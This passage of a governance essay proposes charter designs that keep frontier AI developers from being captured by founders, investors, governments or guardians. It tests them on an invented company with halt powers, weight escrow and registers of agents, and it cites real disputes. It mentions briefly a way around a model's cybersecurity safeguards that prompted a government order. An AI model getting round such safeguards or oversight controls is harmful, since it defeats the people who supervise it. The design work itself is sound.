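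No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Other states have also used general laws against OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition that cited consumer protection and privacy statutes when it asked OpenAI to preserve evidence and stop the tests that led to the attack. Stan (2026), *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that New York demanded internal policies and records on user data in a separate consumer investigation. Attorneys general who did not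 sign the 2025 agreements can use these laws, and someone who captures OpenAI cannot remove them by rewriting its charter.

The claim about misleading statements gives voluntary safety policies some legal force. If a company tells customers that it monitors every test, and it doesn't, a state may be able to sue even though the company never signed a contract requiring the monitoring. But careful lawyers may then advise the company to promise less. A designer can reduce that temptation by putting the safety policy's minimum contents in the charter.

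### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk sued as a co-founder and donor to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. He accused the company of betraying its charitable mission by taking billions from Microsoft and planning to become a for-profit business. He sought as much as $134 billion from the two companies, but the jury rejected his claims in May 2026.

The verdict did not establish that OpenAI had kept its founding promises. A plaintiff can lose because he sued too late or never had a clear agreement, and neither would excuse the defendant from its duties to other people. The attorneys general were not plaintiffs and can still enforce their own agreements. By its own terms, California's memorandum does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

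The case shows the risk of relying on early statements of purpose. If founders want donors to be able to enforce the mission, they should say so in a signed agreement that identifies the promise, the people who may sue and the remedy. They also need to choose those people carefully. Musk founded a rival AI company, and in 2025 he bid $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI accused him of trying to take control for personal gain. Whatever his motives, a right to sue can help a competitor weaken a company or extract a settlement. It is safer to let donors seek an order that the company keep its promise, but not damages or assets for themselves.

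Musk lost the trial, but most of what outsiders know about the safety committee's two requests for a delay comes from its chair's testimony there. A court can compel a director to answer questions under oath, which voluntary reporting doesn't involve. But the testimony about how often OpenAI's committee had used its main power was only a few sentences long, and getting it took a lawsuit by a billionaire.

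### Letting outsiders check

Enforcement depends on someone noticing the breach. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome these pledges but argue that an evaluator with access but no authority is closer to an auditor than to a bank supervisor, who can order a bank to change course. They recommend that evaluators be paid from a fund shared by several laboratories, take unresolved concerns to the board and then to an independent body, and have the power to stop a short list of actions.

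The proposed independent body could receive no more than 20 per cent of its money from any one contributor, so it would need at least five contributors. Anthropic and OpenAI could not fund it by themselves. Investment funds could supply the rest, though those with large stakes in either company would have conflicts of interest.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest two records that a developer could start keeping immediately. One is a "governance map", which lists who holds each important power, who can override them, and which body must be told about an override. For OpenAI, it would show that the safety committee can block a release, that the nonprofit's board can change the committee's authority, and that the nonprofit must first notify California's attorney general. Anyone could then see that directors who also sit on the company's board could weaken the committee.

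The other record, a decision register, covers each consequential decision, including those made long before a release. Each entry records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and what happened afterwards. OpenAI's decision to resume its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026 would have been a good candidate for an entry, which would have named the person who accepted that the patch was enough and included any warning they rejected. An independent supervisor would see the full entry, while the public would get a summary. Critics' names would stay private to protect junior staff.

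Both records could help prevent capture, because a captor usually has to override somebody. They could also show the captor whom to bribe, threaten or replace. The developer could publish which office holds each power and who appoints that office's holder, while keeping the names of the most vulnerable keyholders confidential.

The proposal also includes a check on whether evaluators can keep up. A developer would publish how long it took to build each model and how long outsiders took to complete an agreed review. If it builds a model every four months and a single team takes six months to review each one, after two years the developer will have built six models and the team will have reviewed four. A long review is not necessarily a good one, but if the queue grew, the guardians would know to slow development or pay for more reviewers.

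None of this would work unless someone outside the company could verify the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep the original logs, because the company could change what it counts. They compare their ideas with fifty older practices, from football referees to bank supervision, but say these are illustrations, not evidence that the measures would transfer to AI.

A law can impose checks on companies that would never adopt them voluntarily. OpenAI asked California to require both shutdown controls and independent audits. The governor has since signed two bills on safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An audit law would help most against capture if the company could not choose or dismiss its auditor. The auditor should also examine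 who controls the company, because a model can pass every technical test while its owner uses it for private ends.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker because it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised "robust internal controls", but if one of them ignored the accord, the government could criticise the company or withhold contracts, not sue it for breaking the accord. The accord does give guardians a public commitment to quote when executives resist their requests, but it does not protect against capture by the government that arranged it.

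### When the government is the captor

The US government put pressure on Anthropic in early 2026 without having to change the company's charter or replace its trustees. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, roughly a day's sales for the company by that autumn. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

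Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritise work needed for national defence. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Losing one contract would have done little harm, but the label could frighten away businesses that wanted to keep selling to the military.

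Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a separate law, while it considered the case. Courts can restrain a government that misuses its powers, but a company may have to survive months of lost business before a final ruling.

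The trust and the founders' share had little to do with this dispute. The government had power over the company without a board seat, as a customer, a regulator and potentially the source of a binding order. A charter can let a company refuse a customer, as Anthropic did, but not a lawful order, because a charter is a private document that takes its force from the law. Directors who disobeyed could face fines or prison, and officials could approach the cloud suppliers instead.

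A charter can still make a government act openly and prove that its order is lawful. It could require the guardians' consent to any contract for military or police use, and to any change in the limits on that use. It could also require the company to have independent lawyers review every unusual order, to challenge any that appear unlawful, and to tell the guardians and the public as much as the law allows. A legal fund outside the chief executive's control would help pay for these challenges. These measures work best where courts are independent and the government obeys them.

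State and federal governments can also check each other. California's attorney general has opposed repeated federal attempts to block state regulation of AI, and Trump has signed an order aimed at state AI safety laws. If Congress overrode those laws, ordinary charity and contract law would probably still apply, though a company might argue that the override also voided the safety terms in its agreement with a state. A designer should therefore not rely on a single official to enforce the rules.

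### Moving some control abroad

If keyholders are spread across several countries, the number who can safely live in each depends on the quorum. Suppose any *q* of *n* keyholders can use a power. A government could force them to use it if at least *q* lived in its country, and could stop them from using it if fewer than *q* lived elsewhere. So the most that can safely live in any one country is the smaller of *q* − 1 and *n* − *q*.

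| Keyholders who must agree, out of seven | Most in any one country | Fewest countries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Two | Four |
| Four | Three | Three |
| Five | Two | Four |

A four-person quorum is the easiest to protect in this way. The calculation assumes that governments do not cooperate, so three close military allies should perhaps count as one government. Citizenship and family ties matter as well as residence, because a government can pressure a keyholder abroad through relatives at home.

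A quorum cannot switch off a data centre if the operator has orders to keep it running, however widely the quorum's members are spread. If the trust moved to Switzerland, the US government would still have power over an American developer's offices, staff and servers. Moving control abroad could also lead to a national security review, especially if foreign trustees could choose most of the directors. Officials might then treat the company as a foreign risk and have a stronger excuse to take it over.

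The foreign country could itself capture the developer. Its courts might order the trustees to act, or its government might demand access to models in return for legal protection. Moving abroad can also help a company's leadership escape oversight. That makes OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California useful, since the state's attorney general has already shown that he will sue.

Giving people abroad a veto seems better than giving them the power to act alone. For example, the charter could require two foreign guardians to consent before the company lifts its limits on military use or changes the rules for choosing guardians. A government could still issue a lawful order to the company, but could not use a compliant board to make the change look voluntary. The founders should arrange this before the company signs its first large government contract, because moving control abroad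 during a dispute would look like an attempt to escape the law.

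## Combining the designs and testing them against attempts at capture

A sunset clause does not restrain a wayward trustee, and trustees cannot refuse a lawful government order. A developer that wants protection against every likely captor must therefore combine several safeguards, which can interfere with one another. The invented company Larkfield illustrates how such a combination might work over ten years.

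### Larkfield, an invented developer

Larkfield's three founders start with 80 of its 100 shares, and early staff own the other 20. Each share held by a founder carries ten votes at first, three from year 3 and one from year 6. The founders' votes fall sooner if an outside evaluator finds that a model has reached a danger level named in the charter. The company raises money in years 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, each time selling new shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged total. The founders never sell their shares.

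A charity, the Larkfield Foundation, holds one special share with no claim on profits. The share lets the foundation elect a growing number of the company's seven directors. From the first day, the foundation can also veto selling the company, changing its purpose, moving it to another state, releasing or licensing a frontier model, or accepting any investment that depends on changing these rules. Seven guardians run the foundation. An assembly of universities, charities and professional bodies later chooses some of the guardians, if the assembly meets tests of turnout and independence.

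Any three of seven keyholders can halt the system for up to 72 hours, but the halt ends after a day unless a retired judge confirms that a listed event has occurred. Four keyholders can extend the halt. An encrypted copy of the newest weights is held in escrow. Five other people each hold part of the decryption key, and any three of them can unlock the copy together. After a confirmed capture, five keyholders can order the weights sent to four custodians if a second judge agrees. The keyholders may publish only models that an outside evaluator has already cleared.

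| | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' part of the shares | 80.0% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 26.2% |
| Founders' part of the votes | 97.6% | 75.9% | 32.8% | 26.2% |
| Directors the foundation elects, out of seven | One | Three | Four | Four |
| Who chooses the seven guardians | Founders three, outside bodies four | Guardians three, outside bodies four | Guardians three, outside bodies two, assembly two | Guardians two, outside bodies two, assembly three |
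| Halt power | In the charter, no keyholders yet | Three of seven | Three of seven | Three of seven |
| Escrow | In the charter, nothing deposited | Records and safety findings | Records and newest weights | Records and newest weights |
| Who can replace the chief executive | Founders | Founders | The foundation's directors | The foundation's directors |

The change in year 6 cuts the founders' share of the votes from 59.4 per cent to 32.8 per cent. Until then, they elect most of the board. The foundation can block some of their decisions and the keyholders can stop their models, but nobody can dismiss a founder whom the other two support.

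### A chief executive who defies dismissal

In year 7 the foundation's four directors dismiss the chief executive. He calls the vote invalid, keeps the administrator passwords and tells security to turn the directors away.

Something similar happened at Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm. Its board voted 7 to 1 to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, but he held the company seal, and in China whoever holds the seal can sign for the company. SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century* describes how Wu ousted executives loyal to Arm and used guards paid by Arm China to keep Arm out of the offices. Arm first tried to replace him in 2020. When it tried again two years later, he refused to leave, according to ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed*. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*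 reports that Arm went to court for new registration documents and a new seal before it replaced him.

An American developer's equivalent of the seal is its administrator passwords and the authority to instruct its bank and cloud supplier. Larkfield's first defence is therefore its contracts with the bank and the cloud supplier, which have agreed to take instructions from whomever the board's secretary certifies as chief executive. The secretary reports to the foundation's directors. If the supplier changes the passwords within an hour, the dismissed chief executive keeps an office and some guards but loses access to the models. If he uses a model anyway, the keyholders can halt it. They need to hold out only for weeks, because Delaware's courts have a fast procedure for deciding who lawfully holds a corporate office.

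A dismissed executive's orders may still be carried out because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, an AI agent carries on with an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. They propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Larkfield's register should also suspend all of an executive's agents when he is dismissed. This will matter more as agents take over staff work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that agents already write over 90 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic, and that people review less than 0.01 per cent of internal agent activity. If the company depended less on its staff, a threat to resign like the one at OpenAI in 2023 would put less pressure on the directors to take the executive back, but staff who wanted him gone would also have less power over him.

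The defence fails if he copied the weights before the vote. It also fails in year 4 if he is a founder with his co-founders' support, because the foundation's three directors cannot outvote the founders' four.

### Investors who make funding conditional

In year 5 a fund offers Larkfield $10 billion for a fifth of the company, on condition that the foundation give up the fourth director it is due to gain the next year. The foundation can veto conditional investments before anyone signs. Suppose the only other investor sets no conditions but wants a quarter of the company for the same $10 billion. Existing owners would keep 75 per cent of the company instead of 80, so each would have a sixteenth less than under the fund's offer. At the fund's valuation of $50 billion, the total difference is $2.5 billion. The foundation bears none of that loss, which makes it easier for the guardians to refuse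 the fund's offer, but the founders and staff bear a good part of it and will press them to accept.

The guardians should find out how much the fund cares about the condition. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The nonprofit kept control anyway, and SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports. OpenAI had given up its cap on profits, so Larkfield's guardians might also do better to concede on financial terms than on votes.

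Investors could also try to avoid the veto by merging Larkfield into a company with a different charter. *AI Governance*, an essay by the crypto venture capital fund Variant, cites the advertising company The Trade Desk as a warning. The company's charter required a two-thirds vote for changes, but a Delaware court let it move to Nevada on a simple majority because the clause did not mention such a move. Larkfield needs wording similar to OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, which avoids part of this problem by requiring the nonprofit's approval for changes that harm its special shares, even those made through a merger.

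No wording helps if the company is about to close and has no other source of money. A partner can also hire the company's staff without buying the company. Microsoft did this in 2024 when it hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer with a public benefit charter. Larkfield's suppliers have promised not to recruit its staff as a group after a dispute, but that promise doesn't cover companies that have no contract with Larkfield.

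### A government order

In year 7 the US government orders Larkfield to keep foreign nationals away from its newest model. None of Larkfield's safeguards acts before the company obeys.

Anthropic had hours to respond to such an order in 2026. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were concerned about a way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, but Anthropic considered the problem narrow. The company shut off both models for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm called the order the first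 known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

An order like this would hamper Larkfield's design, which deliberately spreads power abroad. Larkfield has no more than two keyholders in any country so that no one government can control the halt, which means five of the seven are probably foreign nationals. They could still vote for a halt based on the judge's finding, but could not examine the model themselves. Any foreign custodian would probably have to wait for a licence.

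Larkfield's charter requires outside lawyers to review the order and the company to inform the guardians within a day, if the law allows. The guardians become more useful when the company negotiates. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

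These look like ordinary security conditions, and they don't show that the government captured Anthropic. But a frightened or friendly board could accept much broader terms to get a product back on sale. Larkfield should need the guardians' consent to any promise that goes beyond the original order or outlasts it. Requiring consent would do little if officials could keep the terms secret from the guardians or order the cloud supplier to run a model that the keyholders have halted.

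### Guardians with a cause of their own

In year 8, four of Larkfield's seven guardians decide that the company should not serve any business that sells to an army. They believe this benefits humanity. The directors they elected begin to cancel contracts, including one with a hospital supplier.

Either the company or the assembly can take the decision to an independent arbitrator, who can suspend it while considering whether it falls within the mission. The arbitrator needs a mission narrow enough to apply. Variant recommends one that a court could measure, such as releasing frontier models only after a named safety evaluation, and criticises the egg company Vital Farms for listing "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits. If Larkfield's mission were just to benefit humanity, the guardians would probably win. However, a narrow mission may leave out a danger that nobody had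 thought of in year 0.

If the arbitrator cannot help, the assembly and the outside bodies can replace the guardians they chose when those guardians' terms end. The guardians fill only three seats themselves, so the assembly or an outside body must have chosen at least one of the four.

The last resort is an investor override, which needs 75 per cent of the votes not held by the founders. After the funding round in year 8, that equals 55.3 per cent of all votes. If the rule counted the founders' votes, the other stockholders could not reach 75 per cent alone, because they hold only 73.8 per cent. The founders could then block an override to protect guardians who owed them a favour.

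Fried and Reiter expect an override to make guardians timid. To lessen this effect, Larkfield's version lets investors remove the guardians but leaves the special share with the foundation, and the outside bodies fill the seats until the next regular appointments. Investors therefore have less to gain from using the override than if they received the seats or the share. But if they used it twice in three years, the next guardians would learn to avoid whatever led to the removals.

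A state official can sometimes correct guardians when nobody inside the organization can. When the Hershey Trust tried to sell the chocolate company in 2002, no shareholder vote could stop it, but Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale, according to Variant. Larkfield's state, however, might well agree with the guardians about armies.

### A false claim that the leadership is compromised

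In year 9 the keyholders receive a recording of the chief executive selling the weights and matching access logs, both forged by a rival. Three keyholders order an emergency halt, as they should, because waiting could be disastrous if the evidence were real.

The judge now has 24 hours to compare the company's logs with copies that an outside party received as the events happened. If the check exposes the forgery, the halt ends. Larkfield has sales of $50 million a day, so the halt costs it about $50 million, which seems tolerable for a reversible mistake.

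A mistaken transfer of the weights would be much worse, so any transfer requires a second judge. Suppose each judge would accept a good forgery one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1 per cent. If the second judge repeats the first one's mistake half the time because they see the same files, the chance rises to 5 per cent. The second judge should therefore gather new evidence, preferably by questioning people in person.

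OpenAI and Microsoft have used outside verification for a different kind of claim, that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board was once going to decide when this had happened, and that decision would effectively have ended the partnership with Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The date is useful because it prevents either side from gaining indefinitely by delaying the panel.

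The judge can miss the forgery if the forger has also altered the outside logs. Or the forger may only want to halt the system. Larkfield's leaders need the guardians' consent to sign large contracts during a halt, so a rival could time the forgery to win a customer. The guardians should be ready to approve ordinary business within hours.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Adding keyholders makes a quorum harder to capture but also makes leaks more likely. Larkfield has seven keyholders, seven deputies, seven guardians and five people who hold parts of the escrow key. If all 26 saw the same safety findings and each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 41 per cent. If only the guardians saw them, the chance would be 13 per cent. The keyholders should normally receive only the judge's finding and the evidence for it.

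Reducing the founders' power can remove the guardians' only strong opponents. If Larkfield had ended the founders' extra votes in year 3 and given the foundation four directors at the same time, the guardians would have controlled the company before the assembly had chosen any of them. Waiting until year 6 gives the assembly time to prepare, but leaves the founders in charge for three more years, in which they might build their most dangerous model. The early trigger for a dangerous model reduces that risk but brings back the problem of unopposed guardians, so the arbitrator has to be available from the beginning.

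Handing control to a wider body could conflict with charity law. OpenAI's agreement with California does not bar the nonprofit from giving up control, but the nonprofit's directors still have to serve the charity's purpose. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's first restructuring plan, argued that the central question was whether the change would advance or threaten that purpose. Larkfield mostly avoids this question because the foundation always keeps the special share. The assembly gains influence by choosing guardians, under rules that were in the foundation's charter from the start.

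Charity law also complicates the foundation's funding. If Larkfield provided nearly all of its money, the tax authorities might treat it as a private foundation and apply the 20 per cent limit on voting stock. The foundation therefore needs many donors, or a separate trust to pay for its lawyers and tests.

If the keyholders halt a model because it is dangerous, sending its weights to custodians creates more copies to control, and publishing them makes the halt pointless. A long halt on all use of the weights could also start the release process unintentionally, because Larkfield must deposit its newest weights every three months and a missed deposit counts as evidence of capture. The charter should suspend the deposit deadline during a halt and forbid any transfer of the weights after a halt prompted by an accident.

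### An order of adoption

The charter should include each limit before the people it restrains have the power to refuse it. This applies to guardians as well as founders and investors, because guardians may resist an arbitrator once they control the board.

Before Larkfield takes any outside money, its charter therefore needs to include the foundation's share and vetoes, the dates when the founders' voting power declines, the rules for choosing and removing guardians, the arbitrator, the investor override, and the powers to halt and to deposit. These clauses should also bind any successor company. Some of the people and equipment can be put in place later, as long as somebody has a reason to meet the deadline.

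| What can wait | Deadline | If Larkfield misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the foundation's lawyers and tests | Second funding round | The round cannot close |
| Naming and training the keyholders | First large training run | The outside bodies name them, and the run waits |
| Escrow and approved custodians | First frontier release | The foundation withholds consent to the release |
| The assembly's first vote | Year 6 | The outside bodies fill its two seats for up to two years |

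The founders' votes should fall automatically, since otherwise the founders could delay the change. Halts should also end automatically unless somebody extends them. But publishing weights, sending them to custodians, destroying them and removing guardians should never be automatic, because a forged log or a missed message could then cause irreversible harm. The assembly should also not gain seats automatically on a set date, but only after an auditor has checked whether one organisation controls its members. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also not automate the decision to let a system act faster than people can respond. They would allow it only in advance and with two keys.

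### Other proposed orders

Variant's order is the closest to Larkfield's. Variant recommends that a founder start with a charter clause requiring more than a simple majority to change the mission. A veto, control by a foundation or a perpetual purpose trust would follow at later milestones, such as a funding round, a capability threshold or a stock market listing. Variant cites a study by Jens Dammann, which found that only four of the nineteen public benefit corporations trading on American markets in 2024 had taken even the first step of requiring a larger majority to weaken their mission.

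Both orders rely on writing the later stages down early, but Variant would add the veto later, while Larkfield's foundation has one from the first day. Variant's reason is that strong controls make it harder to raise money, which is a serious concern for a company with no product, though Variant is itself an investor. It also says that investors accept a veto over a short list of decisions more readily than an open-ended one. A veto over a short list therefore seems workable from the beginning, and it protects the company in the years when a founder or an early investor could most easily cancel the later stages. Variant's order does not include escrow or a triggered release.

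*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a similar handover for an economy of AI agents. The charter would set a timetable for reducing a foundation's board seats as the system grew and showed that it could govern itself. The board would keep a veto over changes to core safety rules. Larkfield instead keeps the foundation's seats and changes who chooses the guardians, because a charity may find it hard to give seats away. The agent proposal is so far only a set of design requirements.

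Rosenbacke and colleagues propose nearly the opposite order. They ask developers first to publish who holds each power, then to sign a contract giving an outsider the authority to stop them, and finally to accept a law. This order suits an existing company whose investors and founders already have the votes to refuse anything stronger. A new company can write the authority to stop it into its charter before investors arrive, and publish the list of powers on the same day.
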